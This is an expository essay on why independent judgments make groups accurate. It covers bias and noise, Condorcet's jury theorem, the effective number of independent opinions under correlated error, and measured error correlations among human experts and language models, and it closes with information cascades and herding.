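# Independent judgment and the accuracy of groups

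## Why independent judgments make a group accurate

The "wisdom of crowds" is the tendency of an estimate pooled from many people to be more accurate than most of their individual estimates. The standard example is a competition at a livestock show in Plymouth, England, where visitors paid sixpence to guess what a fat ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the entry cards afterwards. *Vox Populi* (Galton, 1907) reports that the median of the 787 usable guesses was 1,207 lb, while the ox's dressed weight was 1,198 lb.

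Galton's figures for the median guess and the ox's weight were both slightly off. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked them against Galton's worksheets and found that the median was 1,208 lb and the ox weighed 1,197 lb, so the median was 11 lb too high, or about 0.9%. The mean of all the guesses, which Galton gave only later in reply to a reader's letter, was 1,197 lb, exactly the ox's weight. Individual competitors generally did much worse, with half guessing below 1,162 lb or above 1,236 lb. Going by Galton's table, roughly one in ten came closer than the median, and only one matched the mean.

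These people knew something about oxen, and some were butchers and farmers. The fee deterred practical jokers, and Galton thought it important that no speeches had swayed the group. These details matter because averaging reduces one kind of error but not another.

### Bias and noise

Suppose four people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100, and their estimates are 98, 104, 116 and 122. The average is 110, which is 10 too high. Each person's error is the sum of this shared 10, called bias, and the difference between their estimate and the average, called noise.

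| Estimate | Error | Bias | Noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 98 | −2 | +10 | −12 |
| 104 | +4 | +10 | −6 |
| 116 | +16 | +10 | +6 |
| 122 | +22 | +10 | +12 |
| Average: 110 | +10 | +10 | 0 |

Averaging removes the noise but leaves the bias unchanged. (The noise cancels exactly here because the bias was calculated from the same four people. Strictly, bias is the average error of everyone who might have answered, so a sample of four would have some noise left over.) If the noise is independent from person to person and has variance $\sigma^2$, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean, then the noise in an average of $N$ estimates has variance $\sigma^2/N$. Averaging a hundred people's estimates therefore cuts the typical size of the noise to a tenth, but the bias is still 10, however many people answer. Correlated error, the tendency of two people to be wrong on the same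 questions and in the same direction, is an intermediate case that makes the noise shrink more slowly.

A large crowd is accurate only when people's errors scatter around the truth. Sunstein (2004), in *Mobbed up*, a review of James Surowiecki's book *The Wisdom of Crowds*, remarked that Galton's competitors would have produced a useless median if they had been asked how many atoms the ox contained. Sunstein also asked fellow law professors to guess the weight of the fuel on a space shuttle, and their average was nowhere near the correct figure of 4.6 million pounds.

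### The crowd-error identity

There is an exact relation between the error of an average and the errors of the people in it. Let $x_1,\dots,x_N$ be the estimates, $m$ their mean and $T$ the truth. Then

$$(m-T)^2=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(x_i-T)^2-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(x_i-m)^2 .$$

The crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the estimates. This follows from squaring both sides of $x_i-T=(x_i-m)+(m-T)$ and averaging over everyone. The cross term is $2(m-T)$ times the average of $x_i-m$, which is zero, so the average individual squared error equals the variance plus the crowd's squared error.

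For the four estimates above, the average squared error is 190 and the variance is 90. The difference is 100, which is the square of the crowd's error of 10. The identity holds whether or not the estimates are independent or the people making them are competent, so the squared error of the average estimate is never larger than the average squared error of the individual estimates.

Recruiting people who disagree does not necessarily make a group more accurate. Variance enters with a minus sign, but the other term on the right rises with it. A fifth person who says either 60 or 160 would raise the variance from 90 to 472. An answer of 60 would bring the group's mean to 100, which is exactly right, while 160 would bring it to 120, twice as far off as before.

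Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived the identity for groups of neural networks (programs that learn from examples) whose outputs are averaged. They also stated the missing condition, which is that more disagreement helps if the individual errors do not rise. To increase disagreement, they trained five networks on 200 examples but hid a different portion from each, which also made each network less accurate. The group did as well with 40 examples hidden from each network as with none hidden. In other set-ups, hiding examples sometimes helped the group and sometimes hurt it.

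### How often real crowds beat their members

Researchers disagree about what makes a crowd wise. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) notes that some judge a crowd by how its accuracy ranks against that of its individual members, while others require only that its estimate be close to the truth.

On the first standard, the record is modest. In *Wisdom of crowds: much ado about nothing*, Reia and Fontanari (2020) analyzed 8,650 sets of forecasts from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's survey of professional economists. The average forecast beat every individual in 1.7% of cases and most individuals in 66.8%. In one case, 85% of the 39 forecasters did better than their average because four of them had submitted wildly wrong numbers. Reia and Fontanari then replaced the economists with simulated forecasters who had the same spread but no bias,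 and the average beat most individuals 99.8% of the time. The gap between 66.8% and 99.8% is a fair indication of how much shared error reduces a crowd's advantage, although in a single forecast, a shock that every economist missed would look the same as a standing bias.

They conclude that crowds owe their reputation mostly to selective attention, since a member picked at random has a decent chance of beating the average. This is true of how often the member wins, but it ignores the size of the wins and losses. By the identity, the expected squared error of a randomly picked member is never lower than the squared error of the average, and the same holds for absolute error. In the case with four wild forecasts, a random pick would usually have beaten the average, but would occasionally have lost by enough to cancel those gains.

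They also found that the average forecast of gross domestic product was further off when the economists disagreed more (the rank correlations were 0.31, 0.25 and 0.14 for short, medium and long forecasts). This is good evidence against treating a wide spread of opinion as a sign of accuracy, but much weaker evidence about whether a given panel would gain from a member who thinks differently. Some quarters are harder to forecast, and the simulated unbiased crowds showed the same pattern more strongly, because noisier estimates have a noisier average.

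### Condorcet's jury theorem

Many groups choose between two answers and have nothing to average. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out the accuracy of a majority vote in 1785. Braha and de Aguiar (2025), in *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks*, list what the classical theorem assumes. One of two answers is objectively correct, and all voters want the correct one to win. Each voter is right with the same probability $p$, greater than one half, independently of the others, and votes honestly. The probability that a majority of $n$ voters is right, for odd $n$, is then

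$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k},$$

which grows with $n$ and approaches 1. With three voters at $p=0.6$, either all three are right (0.216) or exactly two are (0.432), which makes 0.648.

| Voters | Majority right if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 11 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
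| 101 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The right-hand column is the reversal that Sunstein stressed: when people are more likely wrong than right, a bigger vote makes things worse.

Much of this accuracy depends on the voters being independent. Braha and de Aguiar modeled a group in which some voters never change their answer and everyone else keeps copying people picked at random from the whole population. With three fixed voters who are right and two who are wrong, each imitator is right 60% of the time in the long run, as in the table. But by their formula, the majority of an unlimited number of imitators is right only about 69% of the time, which is about as often as the majority of five independent voters.

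### What independence means

The independence that matters is statistical. Judgments are independent when, with the truth held fixed, their errors do not tend to go the same way. Two good doctors will often agree because both are tracking the same disease, and their judgments can still be independent. They are not independent if, among patients who are ill, a miss by one doctor makes a miss by the other more likely.

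Keeping people apart does not guarantee that their judgments are statistically independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls it a tempting mistake to infer independence from the fact that voters do not influence one another. They may still have read the same witness statement, learned the same method or sat in the same hot room. In Reia and Fontanari's example, people guess how many sweets are in a jar. If the experimenter mentions the number 400 in passing to one group and 800 to another, the two groups arrive at very different averages, though nobody has seen anyone else's guess.

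When the members of a group share the same evidence, adding members improves accuracy only up to a limit. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that in arguably every courtroom, and on many expert panels, everyone learns about the truth only through one shared body of evidence. If that evidence would mislead most jurors in one case out of ten, a jury of ten thousand will still get about one case in ten wrong, because more jurors add readings of the evidence without changing it.

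Dissent is different from independence. A person who disagrees on principle takes cues from the group as much as a person who conforms. Independent people may all agree if the question is easy or they are good at it, and their agreement is excellent evidence. Sunstein makes a related point about NASA, which suppressed doubts among its own engineers before the loss of the shuttle Columbia. NASA needed to hear from those engineers, but would have gained nothing from adding members of the Flat Earth Society.

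*Wisdom of Crowds cluster ensemble* (2016) sets out Surowiecki's four conditions for a wise crowd. Diversity means that each person has some private information, even if it is only an odd reading of known facts. Independence means that each person's opinion is not determined by the people around them. Decentralization lets people specialize and use local knowledge, and aggregation is a mechanism for turning the private judgments into one decision. Surowiecki's "independence" therefore means only the absence of influence. Diversity and decentralization do more to make people's errors differ, because they give people different information to work from.

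Even all four together do not ensure accuracy. Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer (2012), in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds*, note that diversity cannot make a group accurate if it is wholly ignorant or its opinions are heavily skewed. The choice of average matters too. They describe an experiment in which 144 students in Zurich estimated geographical facts and crime figures, and a few very high guesses raised the ordinary mean. That mean was closer to the truth than the students' own first estimates in only 21.3% of cases. The geometric mean, which averages on a logarithmic scale and so reduces the influence of large numbers, was closer in 77.1%.

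### Accurate members and accurate groups

Deference means adopting a view because someone else holds it rather than because one has assessed the reasons for it. It can make every member of a group more accurate while making the group as a whole less accurate.

Suppose eleven people vote on a yes-or-no question. The leader is right 70% of the time and the other ten are each right 60% of the time, all independently. If everyone votes on their own judgment, the majority is right about 77% of the time. If the ten copy the leader instead, each of them improves from 60% to 70%, but the group drops from 77% to 70% because the vote is now just the leader's opinion counted eleven times. With a leader who is right 80% of the time, copying gives 80% and independent voting about 79%. Whether deference hurts the group therefore depends on how good the leader is and how much the others know, and a member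 who looks only at personal accuracy will not notice when it does.

People who exchange reasons and evidence, rather than just deferring to one another, lose some independence because their judgments become more alike, but each may also judge better than before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the net effect on members' competence is likely to be positive in most cases, with possible exceptions when evidence is misleading or opinion leaders are bad.

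All of this applies to a group that has to answer a question now, with what its members already know. A research community also has the slower task of finding better theories and methods over years. Mavrodiev and colleagues draw a similar distinction between the wisdom of a crowd, which measures where its opinions stand at one moment, and collective intelligence, which involves learning. Averaging helps little with the slower task, since the midpoint between two rival theories is usually not a theory. It may still be worth having someone pursue an approach that most people rightly think is unlikely to succeed, because everyone else can adopt it if it works.

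The slower task can also raise a group's accuracy above the limit set by shared evidence. If chemists each run their own test on a liquid, each additional chemist adds new information, not just another reading of the same information. The tests can still all fail for the same reason, for instance if the liquid's acidity spoils them.

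## Counting how many independent opinions a group holds

Averaging a hundred estimates cuts the noise to a tenth only if the errors are independent. If they are correlated, the hundred people do only as well as some smaller number of independent people would. That smaller number is the effective number of opinions.

### The formula

Suppose $n$ people are equally good at estimating something, so that each person's error averages zero and has variance $\sigma^2$. Suppose also that the errors of any two of them have correlation $r$, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for errors that always rise and fall together. The variance of the summed errors is then $n$ variances of $\sigma^2$ plus $n(n-1)$ covariances of $r\sigma^2$, one for each ordered pair of people. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the average error:

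$$\frac{n\sigma^2+n(n-1)r\sigma^2}{n^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1+(n-1)r].$$

An average of $k$ independent estimates has variance $\sigma^2/k$, so the group is worth $k$ independent people when

$$k=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

For 100 people with $r=0.2$, the denominator is 20.8 and the effective number of opinions is about 4.8.

| Group size | $r=0.05$ | $r=0.2$ | $r=0.5$ | $r=0.8$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
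| 3 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Unlimited | 20 | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

For any positive $r$, the effective number never exceeds $1/r$. Each person's error is the sum of a part that everyone shares and a part that is the person's own, and $r$ is the shared part's fraction of the variance. Averaging more people's estimates cancels more of the personal error but none of the shared error, which has variance $r\sigma^2$. This is the same variance as the average of $1/r$ independent estimates.

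If the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.2, a crowd of any size is worth no more than five people whose errors are independent. Anyone comparing two people's errors would probably think them independent, because one accounts for only 4% of the variance in the other.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out this equivalence for a decision maker who consults several sources with normally distributed errors. They remarked that the upper bounds tend to be very low.

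The formula measures redundancy, so a group of poor judges can have a high effective number and still be inaccurate. It also leaves out any bias that is the same on every question, because a correlation depends only on how each person's errors vary around their own average.

### How people who never meet err together

The derivation doesn't require the members to influence one another. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu modeled experts who each take a weighted average of the available cues, such as medical tests or past stock prices, and add random noise. If two experts weight all the cues equally, their opinions differ only because of the noise. When each expert's noise has a quarter of the variance of the cue average, their opinions correlate at 0.8.

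Experts who use different cues can also hold correlated opinions. Suppose each of two experts relies on a single cue that the other ignores, with the same amount of noise, and the two cues correlate at 0.5. By the same model, the experts' opinions correlate at 0.4, even though they have never met or looked at the same fact. Similar training adds to the overlap by teaching experts to weight cues alike. When the cues mislead, experts who rely on them err in the same direction, as Dietrich and List's jurors do when their shared evidence is misleading.

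The formula for the effective number uses the correlation between errors, so the 0.8 and 0.4, which are correlations between answers, should not be put into it. If two doctors diagnose a disease that half their patients have, and each is right 90% of the time with independent errors, their diagnoses correlate at 0.64 because both are tracking the disease. Using 0.64 as $r$ would count the two doctors as 1.2 independent opinions instead of two.

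The same mistake is easy to make with real data. Broomell and Budescu cite a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages it would sell each year, with an average correlation of 0.60 between forecasts. Nearly perfect forecasts would have correlated even more strongly, because sales varied from year to year. Correlated answers are not a problem in themselves, and we can tell how much the forecasters duplicated one another only from their errors.

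### Estimating the correlation from resolved questions

A group that has answered questions with known outcomes can estimate $r$ as follows.

1. Collect questions that every member answered before anyone knew the outcome, preferably without seeing the others' answers.
2. Subtract the truth from each answer and keep the sign. For a forecast, count the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who gave 70% to an event that failed to happen has an error of +0.7, and would have had −0.3 if it had happened.
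3. Correlate each pair of members' errors across the questions, and average over the pairs.
4. Put the average into the formula, and look separately at whether the group's errors average zero.

The sign of each error, meaning whether the answer was too high or too low, matters because some questions are harder than others. If the records show only who was right or wrong, people will tend to fail together on the hard questions, even when they err independently on each one. Signed errors avoid this problem because two independent errors on a hard question are as likely to be in opposite directions as in the same direction.

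When people forecast yes-or-no events, their errors can be correlated even if they share no mistakes. Two people who give 50% to every toss of a fair coin have perfectly correlated errors, though neither has copied the other and nobody could have done better. Averaging their forecasts gains nothing, as the correlation implies. Calculating $r$ separately for the events that happened and those that did not removes the part of the correlation that comes from luck in the outcomes.

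Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, measured correlated error in panels of human experts, recording only whether each expert's estimate was above or below the true value. In one nuclear-safety study, eight experts answered 23 questions and had an average correlation of 0.55, making them equivalent to about 1.6 independent opinions. All eight guessed too low on eight of the questions. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened less than once on average, even allowing for each expert's tendency to guess low. Five property-investment managers had a correlation of 0.32, equivalent to about 2.2 independent opinions.

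Kallen and Cooke could reject independence in only about half of their panels. They took this as weaker evidence of dependence than many would have expected, but they also noticed that the test tended to reject independence in the panels with more questions. Some of the apparently independent panels had answered only eight or ten questions, which is too few to tell. If two people's errors correlate at 0.2 over ten questions, the usual 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.7. With a hundred questions it still runs from 0.00 to 0.38, and over that range a crowd of a hundred could be equivalent to anything from fewer than 3 independent people to more than 70. Averaging over many pairs narrows the interval, but less than the number of pairs suggests, because every pair faced the same questions. A fair way to estimate the uncertainty is to resample the questions, recalculate $r$ each time and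 see how much it varies.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites earlier research that puts the typical correlation between human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3. At that level of correlation, even an unlimited crowd would hold only about three to ten independent opinions.

### Whether followers add anything

Often there are no resolved questions, and an outsider sees only that many experts agree. Philosophers disagree about how much the number who agree should count. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A person who has already heard the guru learns nothing from hearing a follower, even though each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru.

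Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule, which says how far evidence should move a belief. Let $X$ be the event that the guru believes a hypothesis $H$, and $Y$ the event that a follower does. The strength of their joint support for $H$ is

$$\frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid \text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X,H)}{P(Y\mid X,\text{not }H)}.$$

The follower contributes only the second fraction, which is 1 if the follower is equally likely to agree with the guru whether the guru is right or wrong. This is true of a follower who always agrees, and also of one who agrees 80% of the time in both cases. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. A follower's agreement adds evidence only if the follower is more likely to agree with the guru when the guru is right.

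Suppose the guru is right 70% of the time and $H$ starts out at even odds. The guru's endorsement raises the probability of $H$ to 70%. If a follower agrees with the guru 90% of the time when the guru is right and 60% of the time when the guru is wrong, the follower's agreement raises the probability further, to 78%. The follower's opinion therefore adds evidence even though it depends heavily on the guru's.

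David Coady and Jennifer Lackey have both defended giving weight to the number of people who hold an opinion, against Goldman's argument. In their favor, followers usually choose whom to follow and can stop, so a large following may be a sign that many people have found the guru reliable. Because this is evidence about the guru, it helps when the guru's record is unknown but adds little for someone who already knows it. Followers can also copy one another's choices of whom to follow.

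How far an outsider should presume that experts are independent is also disputed. Goldman reports the philosopher John Pollock's suggestion that, without evidence to the contrary, one may assume that one expert's holding an opinion has no bearing on whether another holds it, and so simply count the experts on each side. Goldman replies that people in the same field are very commonly influenced by some third expert, even if they have never influenced each other. That seems right, and the measured correlations support it. But numbers still have some value, since Braha and de Aguiar proved that a very large group of imitators outperforms a single member whenever the fixed voters who are right outnumber those who are wrong. Goldman concludes that a smaller camp can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and less dependent on one another.

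### Tracing opinions to their sources

When outcomes are not yet known, Goldman's condition suggests asking whether a person would have noticed if their source were wrong. Someone who only read the conclusion and repeated it would not have noticed. Someone who ran a separate experiment might have, and so might someone who started from the source's argument, looked for objections the source had not addressed and found answers to them.

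Suppose twelve advisers agree. Eight took their view from one report, three from a second report, and one did a separate analysis. If the advisers only repeated their sources, and the sources are equally good and independent, the group holds three independent opinions. A simple average of the twelve is less accurate than an average of three independent opinions, because it counts the first report eight times. Of the 66 pairs of advisers, 31 share a source, so the average correlation is 31/66, or 0.47, and the formula gives 1.9 effective opinions. Weighting the three sources equally would bring the number back to three. If the second report relied on the first, the number of independent sources would drop to two.

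Where sources overlap only partly, someone has to guess $r$, the correlation between their errors. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared ways of getting people to judge how strongly two quantities are related. Direct estimates of the correlation varied less than estimates derived by other methods, and averaging the results of several methods could improve the estimates. Guessing how strongly colleagues' errors are correlated is probably harder, so it makes sense to try a range of values. Twelve people are equivalent to 5.7 independent opinions at $r=0.1$, 2.8 at 0.3 and 1.8 at 0.5. If the decision would be the same at all three values, there is no need for a better estimate.

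### When agreement is a sign of competence

In *How wise is the crowd*, Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025) argue that an outsider can infer people's competence from their agreement alone. If people's errors are independent and scatter around the truth, the spread of their answers shows how large the errors typically are. If astronomers measure the same distance separately and get nearly the same figure, their method must be good, since bad methods would have produced scattered figures.

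Pfänder and colleagues simulated nearly a million people of varying competence, sorted them into groups and had them estimate a number. Groups whose answers were closer together were more accurate and more competent, whatever the mix of ability in the population. The same was true when people chose among a few options. Agreement was always a much better sign that the answer was right than that the people were skilled, because an unskilled person can be lucky. In six experiments with 1,197 participants in the UK, people inferred both accuracy and competence from agreement, but less strongly when the people answering had a systematic bias.

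The inference assumes, as the simulation did, that people are independent and unbiased. When errors have correlation $r$, the expected variance of the answers around their own mean is only $\sigma^2(1-r)$. At $r=0.8$, someone who estimated the typical error from the spread of answers would put it at less than half its true size. As the correlation rises, people agree more closely, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. Pfänder and colleagues note that people overlook many of the ways in which informants depend on one another, so we can expect them to trust agreement too much.

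### Correlated errors among AI models

Correlated error is easy to measure in language models because a researcher can ask each model the same questions and be sure that none saw another's answers. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' signed errors correlated at 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82 for the three pairs. At the average correlation of 0.77, three models from three companies were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Some outcomes may have been in the models' training data, so Spiro repeated the analysis without the questions on which all three were nearly certain and right. The correlation on the remaining 414 questions was 0.78.

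Some of that correlation comes from luck, as in the coin-toss example, because Spiro pooled the events that happened with those that did not. The models also worked from the same short description of each question. But much of their error was avoidable, since their mean squared errors were 0.16 to 0.18 and the Metaculus crowd's was 0.08. The figure also correctly measures the gain from averaging, which gives an error variance only about 15% lower than a single model's.

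These models are now old, but newer ones also share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On 1,000 items, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were worth only 2.18 independent votes (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). Adding more similar models could raise that to at most about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all agree on a wrong answer. Kohli scored the models only as right or wrong, so question difficulty could have inflated the correlation. When Kohli tested this by shuffling each model's errors among questions of similar difficulty, the correlation fell to 0.06.

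The corresponding figure for human annotators on the same material was 5.8. The comparison is probably biased in the humans' favor, because the "correct" answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen, so a mistake that most people make would count as correct.

More accurate language models tend to share more of their errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice tests, and counted how often two models that were both wrong had picked the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, while random picks would have matched a third of the time. Unrelated people would also match more than a third of the time, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, and so did more accurate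 models, even when their makers and designs differed.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern when models picked the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from five small models had an error correlation of about 0.2 and were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges.

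Wrong labels in the answer key might explain part of this difference, since models that get nearly everything right will all appear to fail on the mislabeled questions. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the small models' correlation, but those models were wrong on more than a third of the questions. For models that are wrong on 8%, a few bad labels could be a sizeable share of the apparent errors.

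Their results also show why the effective number should not be the only goal. On the 400 questions that all the models answered, a majority vote of the ten small judges was right 60% of the time, counting ties as wrong, while a majority vote of the three strong models was right 93% of the time. Adding five small judges to six strong ones doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, because strong and small models rarely failed together, but raised the majority vote's accuracy only from 90% to 91.5%. This was still slightly worse than the three strong models from different companies.

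Adding a model whose forecasts differ from the others' can help a group more when that model is also accurate. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) searched for the best team of five forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions. Leaving out Grok 4, which was only the third most accurate model by itself, lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points on a scale where always saying 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, whose forecasts resembled each other, lowered it by less than 0.1. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because the researchers chose the best team on the same questions they used to score it.

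A group's answers can vary independently around their own average and still share an error, because that average may be wrong. This can make repeated answers from one model look independent when they are not. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's repeated estimates of a quantity within a single run had correlations close to zero when measured against their average for that question. When measured against the model's average over all its runs, estimates from the same run correlated at up to 0.65, because some runs used different versions of the prompt. Across questions, different models' errors correlated at 0.59, and at that correlation thirty draws count as only 1.65 independent ones.

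An average of pairwise correlations also doesn't determine how often everyone is wrong at once. Suppose three people are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two. If their errors are fully independent, all three are wrong together one time in eight. But if the number of people who are wrong is always odd, the pairwise correlations are still zero and all three are wrong one time in four. If the number is always even, they are never all wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that all 67 models missed the same 5.2% of mathematics problems, more than twice the rate predicted from their pairwise correlations. Only 17 problems make up that 5.2%, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Counting unanimous errors directly is worthwhile for someone who fears them more than ordinary inaccuracy.

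Correlated errors among models would matter more if people adopted them. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, comparing the crowd's forecasts shortly before the release with those from the following February. The crowd moved towards the models' later forecasts, but mostly because both its new forecasts and the models' were closer to the truth. After allowing for that, the crowd moved about 0.2 percentage points towards the models for every 10 points between them, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to +0.7. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. People had also had just two months to start relying on a new tool, and Metaculus forecasters had little reason to copy the models because their own forecasts were better.

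## Recognising an information cascade

Errors can become correlated just because people answer one after another. If each person sees what earlier people chose but not why, then after a few similar choices, the next person may sensibly follow them even when their own evidence points the other way. In an information cascade, each person rationally follows earlier choices, so the choices stop revealing anyone's private evidence. Cascades are one form of herding, which means moving towards others' answers for any reason, rational or not.

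Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, and Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, developed the theory independently. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch give the example of a manuscript submitted to one journal after another. A referee who can't judge it perfectly and learns that another journal rejected it should lean towards rejection. If it is rejected again, the next referee learns of two rejections and should lean further towards rejecting it.

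### How a cascade starts

Suppose people take turns choosing between two options, A and B. One is better, and before anyone sees any evidence, each is equally likely to be the better one. Everyone has a private signal, a piece of evidence that nobody else sees. Each signal is right two times in three, independently of the others. People see the earlier choices but not the signals behind them, and anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced follows their own signal.

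A signal for A doubles the odds that A is better and a signal for B halves them, so one of each cancels out.

1. The first person follows their own signal, which tells everyone else what it was.
2. If the second person's signal matches the first choice, they make the same choice. If it doesn't, the two signals cancel and the second person follows their own. Either way, the choice reveals the signal.
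3. If the first two people chose differently, the third is back in the first person's position. If both chose A, the odds are 4 to 1 for A. A signal for B would only reduce them to 2 to 1, so the third person chooses A whatever their signal.
4. The fourth person knows that the third would have chosen A in any case, and so learns nothing from that choice. The fourth therefore faces the same odds as the third and also chooses A, as does everyone after.

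A cascade starts as soon as one option leads by two. In each successive pair of people, both signals are right with probability 4/9, both are wrong with probability 1/9, and otherwise the pair splits and the process starts again. A cascade is therefore four times as likely to be right as wrong, so it is wrong one time in five. On average, it starts after 3.6 people.

The length of the queue makes no difference after that. The hundredth person is right 80% of the time, about as often as a majority vote of five independent people (79%). Someone who collected all hundred signals and went with the majority would be wrong about 3 times in 10,000.

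The exact error rate depends on what people do when their evidence is balanced. Bikhchandani and colleagues assumed that people toss a coin, which makes some early choices uninformative. Cascades would then be wrong two times in seven.

Everyone in the queue is choosing sensibly. A follower who would have been right 67% of the time alone is right 80% of the time by joining in, but their choice adds nothing to what later people know. Banerjee calls this harm to others the herd externality, and illustrates it with a hundred people choosing between two neighboring restaurants. General opinion slightly favors restaurant A, at 51% to 49%. Ninety-nine people have private signals that B is better, but the one person with a signal for A chooses first. The second person's signal cancels the first person's, so they follow general opinion and choose A, and everyone after them does too. If the second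 person had followed their own signal, the third would have chosen B, and so would the rest.

A slightly better-informed person at the front of the queue can make the group less accurate. Suppose the first person's signal is right 70% of the time and everyone else's is right two times in three. A second person with a contrary signal should defer, because the first person's signal is stronger. The whole queue then copies the first person and is right 70% of the time. It would have been right 80% of the time if the first person's signal had been only as reliable as everyone else's.

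### Why cascades are fragile

In the example, the odds stay at 4 to 1 however many people follow. If someone publishes a new signal for B that is as strong as one private signal, the odds fall to 2 to 1. The next person with a private signal for B is evenly balanced and follows that signal, so choices carry information again. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that even a public signal slightly weaker than one person's private evidence can break a cascade of any length.

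They also calculated how much occasional public evidence helps. With signals that are right 75% of the time, a cascade is right 81% of the time if no public evidence ever arrives. With an average of one public signal per thousand people, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade 86% of the time. With an average of ten, the figure is 98%. Public evidence helps less reliably when it comes before anyone has chosen. If it is weak, it can have the same effect as the slightly better-informed first person and make people ignore their own signals too soon.

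A village in New Mexico may have had an information cascade that later collapsed. None of its 84 corn growers planted a new hybrid in 1945. The hybrid yielded three times as much as the old seed, and 60% of the growers were planting it by 1947. By 1949 only 3% were, because the villagers had decided that it tasted worse.

A wrong cascade can last forever in this model only because every signal has limited strength. No signal can more than double the odds, which isn't enough to overturn odds of 4 to 1. Smith and Sørensen (1996), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, proved that a group can settle permanently on the wrong choice if, and only if, there is such a limit. Without one, someone will eventually receive evidence strong enough to outweigh the odds, however one-sided they become. Everyone who comes later will give that person's dissent great weight, because they know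 that only very strong evidence could have caused it. This is of little practical help, since evidence that strong may be so rare that the expected wait for it is infinite.

### When the same people choose repeatedly

Everyone in these models chooses once, whereas investors and researchers choose repeatedly, with new evidence each time. They eventually notice a mistake, but *Rational Groupthink* (Harel, Mossel and colleagues, 2014) shows that this can take a very long time.

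In one model, everyone receives a new private signal in each period, makes a choice and then sees what all the others chose. The chance that a person is still wrong after $t$ periods falls roughly like $e^{-rt}$ if they work alone, where $r$ depends on the quality of the signals, and like $e^{-nrt}$ if $n$ people share all their signals. If people see only one another's choices, and the signals are normally distributed, the chance falls no faster than $e^{-4rt}$, however large the group is. So in the long run, even a thousand people who see only one another's choices learn more slowly than four who share their signals.

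People learn from one another's failure to change their minds. Suppose everyone starts with the wrong choice. A member whose evidence begins to favour the right one sees that nobody else has switched, and infers that the others' evidence can't be strongly against the consensus. The larger the group, the stronger this inference is, and the stronger a member's own evidence must be before they will dissent. A larger group also has more potential dissenters, but the higher threshold cancels most of that advantage. Once a wrong consensus has lasted long enough, every member very probably has private evidence that favours the right answer but still has good reason to ignore it.

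Harel and colleagues also divided a fixed amount of information among larger and larger groups. As the group size approaches infinity, everyone sticks with the first period's majority choice for any given number of periods, and that choice is right at most 84% of the time. If they pooled their signals, they would be right 98% of the time by the fourth period.

The model assumes that people reason perfectly and never choose something just to inform others. The second assumption matters little. *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks* (2021) extends the limit to people who plan ahead and see only their neighbours' choices. *The Social Learning Barrier* (2025) summarises the underlying argument that if choices were very informative, people would ignore their own signals, and their choices would then stop being informative.

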